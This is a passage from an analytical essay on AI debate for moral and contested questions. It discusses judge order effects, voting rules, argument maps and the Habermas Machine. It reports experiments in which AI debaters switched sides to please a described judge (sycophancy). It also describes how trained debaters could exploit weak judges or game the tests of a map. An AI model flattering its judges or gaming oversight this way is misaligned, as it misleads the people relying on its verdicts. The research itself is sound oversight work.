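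The order in which cases are introduced might also influence expert opinion over years of discussion. In a 2008 article that he quotes in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka discusses a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Most moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley here too. Otsuka wonders whether they think so only because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the variant alongside Switch. When he showed students a looping case after a case similar to Push, most of those who gave an opinion thought diverting the trolley was wrong. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the papers' conclusions.

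No one argued with the participants in any of these experiments, so it is unknown whether a judge who spends weeks hearing capable advocates for both sides would stop being sensitive to order or would only become more attached to the view she formed first.

### Testing whether a verdict depends on its path

Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies in 2018, mainly because speaking first or second might give one debater an unfair advantage. One is to have both debaters write their statements at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds, so that neither can choose to go first. But the judge still has to read one statement before the other. In the toy model, she would adopt whichever she read first, so chance would decide the verdict instead of Alice.

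Another remedy is to hold two debates, with each debater opening one, and have the judge decide who did better overall. This doubles the judge's work, and she cannot forget the first debate before hearing the second. If Alice's opening in the first debate wins her over, Bob's opening in the second comes too late. It would be better to use a different judge for each debate, or a fresh copy of an AI judge. If Alice wins from both positions, the verdict doesn't depend on who spoke first, but it could still depend on which considerations came up early. Six considerations can appear in 720 orders, and two debates cover only two of them.

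A third idea comes from Go, where the player who moves second receives extra points, called komi, to make up for the disadvantage. Irving and colleagues note that using komi in debate would require judges to give scores rather than name a winner. Komi could make training fairer, but it would also hide the effect of speaking order. If the second speaker's bonus exactly offset the advantage of going first, each debater would win half the time, and someone looking only at win rates might conclude that order no longer mattered.

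Asking for the judge's opinion after every statement, as proposed in 2018, would expose a judge who always sides with the last speaker. The judge in the toy model passes this check, since her probability is 80% both after Alice's opening and after Bob's reply. But polling may cause some of the stability it measures. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think their order effects arise partly because people want to be consistent with the answer they have just given, and a judge who has said she favors Alice may keep favoring her for the same reason. Developers could avoid this by giving different judges transcripts that stop at different points and asking each judge only once.

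The tests are more informative together, because different kinds of judge produce different patterns:

| Judge | Opinion after each statement | Debates in both orders | Repeated debates in one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first view she forms | Settles | Verdicts differ | Verdicts agree |
| Sides with the last speaker | Keeps swinging | Verdicts differ | Verdicts agree |
| Guesses | Changes at random | Verdicts differ about half the time | Verdicts differ about half the time |
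| Has a firm answer | Settles | Verdicts agree | Verdicts agree |

A judge who ignores both debaters and votes her prejudice would look exactly like the one with a firm answer.

The judge's prior beliefs are the main difficulty in comparing many independent debates on one question. Carro and colleagues had an AI judge rule repeatedly on each of their 145 questions, with different models arguing. It chose the same answer in 77.7% of consultancies (8 rulings per question), 85.9% of sequential debates (12) and 84.5% of simultaneous debates (24). If these figures are the share of rulings on the more common side, random rulings would score about 64%, 61% and 58%, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance. The judge was clearly more consistent than that, but Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part, so the agreement is weak evidence that the arguments pointed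 one way.

Independent debates may also be too similar. Copies of one model will probably open with the same argument every time, so a hundred debates would go much the same way. To find out whether a different opening would change the verdict, a developer would have to make some of the debaters start with other arguments, even ones they consider weaker.

### Noise, defect or no answer

If the open policy wins 12 of 20 debates, the split may be random variation in judgment. In that case, verdicts should vary as much when debates are repeated in the same order as when the order changes, and a majority vote over more debates would be more reliable. It would take about 100 debates to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one with reasonable confidence.

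Noise cannot explain a verdict that changes systematically with the order of the arguments. McDonald and colleagues describe an argument that the judge is at fault. Order and equivalent wording are morally irrelevant, and two contradictory judgments cannot both be correct, so at least one is wrong even if nobody knows which. Developers can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without an answer key. If changing the order reverses the verdict on 20% of yes-or-no questions, at least 10% of the verdicts across both orders are wrong, because each reversed pair contains one wrong verdict.

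The argument assumes that each question has a single right answer, which a moral realist would accept. But if rightness depends on the judge's own reflection, and that reflection could lead her to either verdict, then neither verdict is a mistake by her standards. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that moral intuitions may be incoherent, since there was no evolutionary pressure for consistency, and Schwitzgebel agreed. On this view, the reversal suggests that the question has no single right answer, at least for this judge.

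Another commenter, Jeremy Pierce, asked why philosophers are at fault for changing their principles to fit their judgments about cases, since reflective equilibrium tells them to do that. Schwitzgebel answered that the fault is in being covertly influenced by the order of the cases, which the philosophers would not accept as a reason for their judgments. His answer suggests showing the judge both debates and both of her verdicts. If she then settles on the same policy whichever debate she heard first, her earlier reversal was an error that she has now corrected. If she defends whichever verdict she reached first, she probably has no view on the question that doesn't depend on the order. A third commenter proposed a similar experiment, telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel did not know what would happen, but he thought the warning might strengthen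 their wish to be consistent. He added that their answers could become stable without becoming right.

Developers could also give the same judge questions that have an answer key. If the order of the arguments changes her verdicts there too, she is probably a poor judge of arguments in general, and training might help her. If it changes her verdicts only on value questions, those questions may have no single answer for her, or there may have been no fact to correct her. A better judge might solve the second problem. If a question has no single answer for her, more debates would not find one, because the majority verdict would depend on how often the developer let each side speak first. In the toy model, the open policy would win most debates if Alice spoke first in 70% of them, and lose most if Bob did.

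## Choosing judges and combining their verdicts

When the order of the arguments changes a judge's verdict, a developer can look for a better judge or ask several. Court decisions depend heavily on who the judge is. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges differed enormously even though courts had assigned the cases at random. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a few simple rules to each judge's decisions in criminal cases. Each judge's rules accounted for 67% to 98% of that judge's cases but predicted other judges' decisions badly. Two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

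### Superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges". They took the idea from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed accurate for years. Much of the amateurs' skill came from methods that other people could learn. Brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later, and the best forecasters did even better in teams.

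Tetlock could identify good forecasters because the events they predicted either happened or didn't. A developer choosing judges for AI debate can score them this way only on questions with known answers, and then has to trust the best scorers on questions without them. Irving and Askell would like filters that don't need known answers, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think. They add that researchers still need known answers to test whether a filter works.

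On a value question, all of these filters favour some moral view. Keeping judges who agree with most other judges would have excluded early opponents of slavery. Keeping judges who agree with experts selects for the moral opinions common among those experts. Comparing judges with people who had more time to reflect seems fairer, but the result depends on which people the developer chooses.

A developer could avoid comparisons and keep the judges whose verdicts stay the same when the order of the arguments changes. This test favours people who apply one rule to everything over people who weigh several considerations.

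Even a test of pure reasoning can change the mix of values on a panel. Suppose a third of the applicants are graduates, and the test passes half of the graduates and a fifth of everyone else. Graduates then make up 56% of the panel. If graduates tend to view congestion charges differently from other people, the panel will lean toward their view, even though the test didn't ask about congestion charges. To limit this, the developer could take the best scorers from each group, or train all the applicants instead of selecting among them. The developer could also have skilled judges rule only on factual questions, such as whether the charge would save more than 7.8 minutes, and have a panel not selected for skill rule on whether the charge is fair.

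### What a majority adds

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority of judges is right more often than a single judge if each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the judges err independently of each other. Under these conditions, adding judges brings the majority's chance of being right closer to 100%. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time.

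The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each of the 11 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and a larger panel does worse. A developer can measure judges' accuracy on questions with an answer key, but on a moral question, a panel whose members share a prejudice may be right less than half the time without anyone being able to tell.

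Independence is also hard to get, especially from AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges from the same family, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. On one benchmark it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Mixing families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent. Applying the paper's statistical model for correlated votes to Condorcet's panel of 11 judges, each right 60% of the time, gives a correct majority about 65% of the time if the correlation is 0.2. If it is 0.7, the majority is right about 60% of the time, which is almost no better than a single judge.

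*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that the median verdict of several AI judges was not significantly better than the best single judge on any test set. Jev, a specialised judging model, was confidently wrong on 83 questions, and on 82 of them the median of three language models was the same wrong answer.

People's errors are probably less alike. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of human judges voted on factual questions about technology. After a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added about one point and weighting about three more. Confidence was informative here, as 75% of the most confident 28% of verdicts were right. On a value question,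 weighting by confidence would give the most influence to people who have never doubted their view.

Judges could also talk to each other before they vote. In the same experiments, human groups did no better after discussing the debate than before (63.0% and 62.2%). In the panels of AI judges, when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated, a copy in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8% of the time) than a wrong one (17.7%). Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

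Panels of different models did better. With seven members, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation. The experimenters had also given these judges different demographic backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference.

### When there is nothing to be right about

Condorcet's theorem is about judges who are all trying to find the same right answer. If moral realism is true, a right answer may exist, and the theorem then applies as long as the judges are better than chance and don't share distortions. Judges with a common evolutionary history and upbringing may fail both conditions.

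If the right answer is what a judge would conclude after long reflection, each judge may have her own. Suppose that after reflection seven of the 11 judges would support the more open immigration policy and four would oppose it, and that each judge's verdict after an hour's debate matches her considered view 60% of the time. A majority vote then favors the open policy only about 58% of the time. If all 11 would reach the same conclusion after reflection, the figure would be 75%, so much of the panel's apparent accuracy depends on assuming that they would agree.

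If there is no right answer, and the judges' reflection doesn't set a standard either, the vote only counts opinions. Counting may still be the best way to decide. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, between two options, majority rule is the only decisive method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never turns against an option because someone has come to prefer it. This argument is about fairness to the voters, so it holds even without a right answer. But it gives no reason to think that a larger panel reaches a better verdict, only that it represents more people.

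### Majorities that contradict themselves

A panel can also contradict itself even when each member is consistent. Suppose three judges agree that a city should adopt a congestion charge only if the charge will cut traffic enough and its burden on low-paid drivers is acceptable.

| | Will it cut traffic enough? | Is the burden acceptable? | Adopt the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
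| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal and political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Debaters can exploit it. Alice, who supports the charge, would want the panel to vote on each premise, and Bob would want a single vote on the charge.

Many debate protocols settle this in Alice's favour by default, because the debate narrows to one disputed step and the judge rules only on that step. The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose five judges assess the immigration policy that must be fair to all 20 families. Each judge thinks it wrongs four families, and no two judges name the same family. Every family then gets four votes out of five for "fair", so a panel that rules on one family at a time will approve the policy, although all five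 judges think it is unjust.

Voting on the premises lets the panel give reasons for its decision and lets skilled judges rule on the factual premise alone. These advantages are a good reason to use it when the judges differ about traffic, but a much weaker one in the case of the 20 families, where it produces a verdict that no member of the panel accepts.

Another problem is that, with three or more options, each one may lose a majority vote to another. Suppose the city can adopt a flat charge, adopt a charge that pays for cheaper buses, or do nothing. Judge 1 mainly wants less traffic and ranks them flat charge, buses, nothing. Judge 2 cares most about low-paid workers and ranks them buses, nothing, flat charge. Judge 3 dislikes taxes and subsidies and ranks them nothing, flat charge, buses. Two of the three prefer the flat charge to the buses, two prefer the buses to doing nothing, and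 two prefer doing nothing to the flat charge. Whatever Alice proposes, Bob can name another option that a majority prefers, even though each judge's own ranking is consistent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule removes this kind of difficulty. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that the group's choice between A and B depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that always meet these modest-sounding conditions are ones that copy one person's ranking.

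Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle than it seems. Cycles often do not arise in practice, for example when people differ only in how much weight they give fairness relative to time, and more weight on fairness always favours the same kind of policy. The theorem also does not apply to rules that use the strength of people's preferences, not just their order, though such rules need a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

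### Averaging, majority, veto or reporting the split

The rule for combining verdicts can decide the outcome even when there are only two options. In the congestion charge example, r is the weight a person puts on fairness relative to time, and a charge that saves 7.8 minutes is worth having for anyone whose r is below 1.3. Suppose the five judges on a panel have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 and 4. Four of them support the charge, so it wins under majority rule. It loses if the panel uses the average weight, which is 1.52, or if each judge has a veto.

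Averaging reflects how much the fifth judge cares, but it rewards her for exaggerating and cannot represent someone who would reject the charge no matter what. Majority rule is harder to manipulate, but the majority can ignore a serious harm to a few people. A veto protects those few, but it keeps the present rules in force whenever one judge objects.

These rules also give the debaters different incentives in training. Under majority rule, a debater sure of six votes out of 11 gains nothing by addressing the other five judges, so it may stop mentioning what they care about. If any judge can block a policy, the debater opposing it needs to persuade only one, and will learn to look for the most easily swayed judge. A reward based on the share of votes gives the debaters a reason to persuade every judge. That seems the best of these rules for training, although a debater could still give up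 one group's support to win a larger group's.

The panel could also report the split and leave the decision to someone else. "Four to one, and the dissenter thinks the burden on low-paid drivers outweighs any likely saving" is more useful to a city council than "adopt". But a split caused by different values looks the same as one caused by noise or a misreading of the traffic data, so the panel has to give its reasons along with the vote count. A council that has to act will still need its own rule for deciding.

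When developers train a model on human ratings, they usually combine the judgments of people who disagree by fitting one scoring function to all the ratings. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this obscures legitimate differences between people, though it grants that developers could design the process to preserve them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) urges developers to use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the resulting work, including proofs that, under certain conditions, some training methods violate basic requirements for combining feedback fairly.

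### Juries made of models

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to keep dissenting views. It starts from a dataset of examples, such as online comments, that many people have labelled, with some information about each person. A model learns to predict how each person would label a new example. The developer then decides who sits on the jury, for instance by reserving four of 12 seats for a particular group. The system repeatedly draws juries with this makeup, averages each jury's predicted verdicts, and reports the median of these averages.

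In AI debate, this would let a developer train debaters against a jury of simulated people whose composition anyone can inspect. The developer would have to state openly, for example, that recent migrants get two of the 12 seats, whereas ordinary training hides the same choice in how raters are recruited. But Gordon and colleagues' method doesn't determine how many seats migrants should have.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes several ways in which an AI system can reflect many people's values. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable one adopts a particular outlook on request, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as the population would. A developer building a panel of judges needs steerable models, so that each judge can take its assigned outlook, and needs the panel's votes to match the population's. The paper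 reports evidence that standard alignment training may make models less representative of the spread of opinion. A panel built from one such model could therefore be more unanimous than the public.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could imitate human judges of different backgrounds. The model was given each judge's age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, and ruled on the same factual claims. After debates, it agreed with the judge it was imitating 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% when it had no description of the judge.

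Even these figures overstate how well the model imitates people. With a persona, the model was right in about 78% of debates, and the people were right in 70%. Two judges with those success rates and otherwise unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time, just because both often find the right answer, and a value question has no right answer for them to agree on. Descriptions did help when the model heard a single adviser, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Carro and colleagues, who used an AI judge for moral questions, also warn that such a judge probably reproduces human judgment poorly where prior beliefs matter most.

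A model that gives the same verdicts as a person may still reach them for different reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models with the way organisations make decisions. In one domain, the models were about equally accurate in their final decisions, even though they differed widely in how closely they matched an organisation's process. This matters in debate because trained debaters, instead of bringing the judge ordinary cases, look for the ones where its verdict is easiest to win. Those may well be the cases where the model and the person it imitates would disagree.

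### Whose values the judge represents

Someone still has to decide whose judgment the panel should reproduce. One reason to choose experts is competence. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have advantages on moral questions because they are trained in argument, understand moral concepts and have time to think about them. A specialist in migration law will also notice consequences that most people would miss. The best objection is that knowing a subject is different from being good at judging a debate, and Irving and Askell note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. In the trolley experiments, the order of the cases influenced specialists in ethics as much as everybody else. Experts also have no special standing to decide how much other people should give up for a stranger.

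The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield wants developers to bring the idea of a jury, 12 ordinary people who decide whether some behaviour is acceptable, into aligning AI systems. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that human groups stay together by reaching shared judgments about which behaviour is acceptable. Someone who joins a group learns to predict these judgments, and she thinks an AI system should do the same.

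In her view, people work out what is acceptable by exchanging reasons under rules, such as the rule that a lawyer must explain any inconsistency with earlier judgments. She rejects the idea that values are data in people's heads that developers can collect and add up, as in an opinion poll. A jury for AI debate could adopt the lawyers' rule and keep a record of its past rulings, so that a debater who wants it to treat migrants differently from last month would have to say why. Because norms change, developers would also have to keep convening new juries. The main objection is that a community can share an unjust judgment, which a jury drawn from it will probably repeat.

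Alternatively, a steerable model can decide each question by the user's own values. This suits questions that affect only the user, such as the choice between Alaska and Bali. It needs no voting rule, so the discursive dilemma and Arrow's theorem don't apply, and no developer or committee gets to settle moral questions for millions of people.

Its weakness is that models may flatter the user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so a system that reflects many views across the population may show each user only her own. An opposing debater should make this less likely, unless both debaters have learned what she likes to hear.

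Letting the user judge the debate also fails when the decision affects other people. A user who asks which immigration policy is fairer is not one of the people it would keep out. A representative jury of the country's residents would exclude those people too, and a panel of its leading experts might as well. Giving would-be migrants seats on the jury would correct this, but deciding how many seats to give them requires deciding how much their interests should count, which is what the debaters were arguing about.

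## Maps of considerations and other results short of a verdict

If a developer cannot decide whose values the judge should represent, the debate could end without a verdict. It would instead produce a map of considerations, which arranges the arguments so that people can see what the disagreement depends on and make the decision themselves.

### What a map contains

A map sets out claims, the support for each one and the best rebuttal. It also marks the cruxes and records who holds which claim. Part of a map for the congestion charge might look like this, with invented entries:

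| Claim | Support | Best rebuttal | Kind of crux | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge would save the average traveller more than 7.8 minutes a day | Traffic counts from similar cities | The counts leave out people who stopped travelling | Fact | About half of traffic experts |
| The burden on low-paid drivers is too heavy | Many have no other way to get to work | Cheaper buses would halve the burden | Fact and value | Most night-shift workers |
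| A city must not sell access to public streets | Streets belong to everyone equally | Cities already charge for parking | Value | A small minority |

Unlike a conditional verdict, a map can also include the resident who objects to the charge at any price.

The political theorists Niemeyer and Dryzek give a reason to want this kind of result. People often cannot agree on an outcome, but they can still reach what the two call meta-consensus, which *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explains as agreement on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which options are open. Two residents who would vote opposite ways on the charge could both accept every row of the table as fair.

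### Building a map from many debates

A debate follows a single line of argument, so it covers only a small part of a map of considerations. Suppose there are five sensible openings and five sensible replies to every statement. After four turns, the full tree holds 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 statements, and the judge has seen four of them.

The developer therefore has to hold many debates and steer them onto different branches. She could ban an opening once debaters have used it, or start a new debate from a claim that went unanswered in an earlier one. Another model would merge claims that differ only in wording and attach each rebuttal to the claim it answers. Judges could identify the cruxes. Filling in the last column requires a survey, since a model's guess about what night-shift workers think may be wrong.

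Merging considerations needs the most care. If the model treats "streets belong to everyone" as another way of saying that the charge is hard on the poor, the minority's objection disappears from the map, and cheaper buses seem to answer it.

### Rewarding debaters for a map

A verdict gives the developer a reward to train on, because one debater wins and the other loses. A map of considerations does not produce a winner, but debaters could compete over which of two maps is better, using a rule that Irving and colleagues suggested for long answers. In their example, each debater commits to a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. The two then reveal and attack small parts of either summary. If debaters did the same with maps, the judge would no longer have to rule on the question itself, but she would need a standard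 for deciding which map is better.

The developer could show the map to supporters and opponents of the charge and ask whether it gives their reasons as they would give them. Average approval would hide the dissatisfaction of small groups. If 90% of the main group approve, but only 10% of a group that makes up 5% of readers do, overall approval is still 86%, so it is better to score a map by approval in its least satisfied group.

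Debaters could raise that score by flattering every group or by including every opinion anyone might hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for a set of views that is both broad and well grounded. It adds that the people who propose the views, and those who judge which are defensible, shape what the test measures. If only residents drew up the list of views on immigration, would-be migrants would be left out before the debate began. Readers can also cheat by complaining that the map misstates their case until they get more space in it.

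Another way to test a map is to show its readers a consideration it leaves out. If many of them change their minds, the map lacked something that mattered to them. This test needs no answer key, but a one-sided map that leaves readers too confident to listen would score as well as a complete one. To check for this, the developer could delete an important item from some copies, then show it to the people who read them. If their views don't change, stable views are not evidence that the map is complete. Other readers may side with whatever they heard last, so the developer should also show some readers a point that the map already contains. If that changes their views too, the test is measuring the order of the arguments.

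The test closest to ordinary debate lets an opponent name an omission. Alice writes the map, Bob names something she left out, and the judge decides whether it matters. Without a length limit, Alice will include all 780 statements and nobody will read them. With a limit, she always has to leave something out, so Bob always wins. A better rule would have Bob also name an item to remove, and let him win only if the swap improves the map.

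The judge then has to decide which of two considerations matters more, which is a smaller value judgment than ruling on the whole policy. Bob may also try to reword an item already in the map and present it as new. As in an ordinary debate, he gains nothing by raising a point the judge doesn't care about.

It would probably be best to train debaters on the omission game and use the other two tests only to check the results, because debaters have much less opportunity to learn to game a test that never affects their reward.

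### Evidence on mapping and coverage

The best evidence that mapping helps people reason comes from teaching. In a 2018 study by Simon Cullen and colleagues, students in a Princeton seminar spent 12 weeks diagramming arguments from philosophy papers. They improved on reasoning questions from the American law school admission test by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. However, students were not assigned to the seminar at random. They also learned by drawing maps themselves, so someone who receives a finished map from an AI system may gain much less.

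Volunteers on Kialo, a public debate website, have worked together to build argument maps on many contested questions, but this does not show whether the maps help readers make better decisions.

Mapping the arguments on a question also requires finding them. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested search systems on about 3,200 contested questions, a third of them from Kialo, and checked whether the top five passages covered every listed perspective. The best system achieved this on about 40% of the questions. Most of the missing material was available to retrieve, since pooling the top 100 results of several systems raised coverage to 89% on a large collection of web pages.

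The systems also tended to return passages that agreed with the wording of the query. Someone who searches for "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" will get more passages that support the claim than someone who searches for the opposite. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 list possible perspectives and then searched for each one. This improved coverage in six of eight set-ups, but by less than four percentage points.

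Chen and Choi tested document search, not what a language model can list by itself. Most questions also had only two perspectives, for and against, usually written by GPT-4, so a very crude map could pass. More relevant to the omission game, two people judging whether a passage contained a given perspective had an agreement score of only 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alice and Bob could therefore often argue about whether a map had left something out.

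*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two newer tests based on what people think. OvertonBench uses human judgments to measure how many viewpoints a model's answers represent. PluralEval extracts opinions from crowd discussions, groups them and has a model check which groups of opinions an answer expresses. Both come closer to scoring a map of considerations, but an answer that only lists viewpoints could do well on them without connecting any claim to its rebuttal.

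### The Habermas Machine

Another result short of a verdict is a statement that a divided group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's test of a system that produces such statements. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. The system avoids the training problem because developers can measure and reward endorsement.

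About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The group privately ranks several of these winners and criticises the top one. The system then drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account.

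Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a promised bonus, so the result does not show that the machine beats professional mediators. In the main experiments, groups moved towards agreement, as the gap between the majority's and minority's shares of the group widened by about eight percentage points. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move.

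The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the new opinions on asylum were better. The assembly left out the expert testimony that such events usually include, and the machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group may endorse an inaccurate statement. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between slant in the statements and the shifts in opinion.

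People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that minorities get this weight only on average, because the voting rule lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and slightly more than half prefer the insulting one, it wins.

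Chooi and colleagues propose giving each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters could block a statement if its members all preferred the same 70% of the possible statements to it. Developers could choose between maps in this way too. A group with 5% of the readers could block only a map that it ranked below 95% of the alternatives, which would protect it from the maps it considered worst without letting it choose the winner. Whoever chooses the pool of alternatives still has a great deal of influence, and the method has been tested only on simulated preferences.

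*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. That criticism also applies to a map that AI systems build and people only read.

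Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reply in part that a group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another. They also concede that rewarding endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. A summary of 1,000 opinions is also hard to check, and they suggest using critiques or a debate between AI systems to do so. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the machine with Pol.is, an online platform that keeps disagreement visible by grouping participants according to how they vote on each other's statements. These groups show where the camps lie, which is most of what the last column of a map requires.

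### When people still disagree

If people read the map and still disagree, someone has to decide what to do. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell advised finding an action that is reasonable to every side, or else waiting. A good map helps people find such an action because it lists the objections a compromise has to meet. A congestion charge that pays for cheaper buses would satisfy many of the people who worry about low-paid drivers, but not the resident who objects to any charge.

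Irving and Askell admit that waiting is not always possible. A driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right around an obstacle, even if she doesn't know which is better. But for long-term safety, they think inaction is usually a safe fallback, since it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

In policy, as the immigration example showed, waiting is also a choice. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper opens with the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which critics said might discriminate against elderly people and ignore medical urgency. Rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and other members of the public led to new rules that won wide praise, but the process took 20 years, during which hospitals still had to give each kidney to someone.

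Whether waiting is sensible depends largely on whether the city could undo the decision. Suppose a congestion charge has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units of benefit a year and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and a year of deliberation would reveal which. Over 20 years, the expected results are:

- adopt the charge permanently now: 20 × (6 − 4) = 40
- wait a year, then adopt it only if it is good: 19 × 6 = 114
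- adopt it now and remove it after a year if it is bad: 2 + 114 = 116

Waiting is far better than a permanent commitment but slightly worse than a trial. Releasing a dangerous AI system resembles the permanent commitment, so Irving and Askell's advice is sound there. But in immigration policy, waiting can be the irreversible option, for instance if a refugee dies after a country turns her away. The calculation also depends on people agreeing on what counts as a benefit, and they often don't.

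If an unresolved debate leaves the present rules in force, a debater who defends those rules only has to keep the dispute going. An official who dislikes change could also cite a long map of considerations as proof that the question needs more study. To prevent this, the developer could include "keep the present rules" on the map as an option, with its own claims, rebuttals and list of people it harms.

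## Experiments with AI debaters on moral and contested questions

Researchers have tested AI debate almost entirely on questions with known answers, so there is little direct evidence about what happens when two models debate moral questions. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this. They held debates on the 145 questions, mostly moral scenarios, to which four AI models had given stable answers beforehand.

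### Debates on 145 moral questions

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Each debater made three statements of about 200 words, and every model debated every other. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question so that none could do well just by being assigned the easier side.

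Some of the questions are real dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should overlook cheating by a student who has had a hard time. Others are hardly contested, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe or whether a personal trainer should claim certifications she does not have. These easier questions affect how to read all the results, because an AI judge probably has a firm view on bribery before either debater speaks.

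Before each sequential debate and consultancy, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues had written the description to clash with the model's own answer. For example, a model that had put duty above revenge read about a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but they rarely switched when they got no description.

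Expecting an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would contradict them, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Carro and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model adopts its listener's views to please them. That label may be too harsh, since the prompt told the models that their goal was to convince the judge and win. But debate training sets the same goal, so trained debaters may do the same if they can choose their side and know something about the judge.

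### Arguing for and against one's own view

Debaters won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In the simultaneous debates, o3 scored 111, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88. Every model's rating was higher when it argued for its own view than against it. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as o3 when both defended their own views, but fell behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its own.

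Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably shares their view that judges should not take bribes. If so, it would rule against the bribe whether or not the debater opposing it was sincere. Having every model argue both sides does not remove this problem, because the judge would still favour the side the model believes in.

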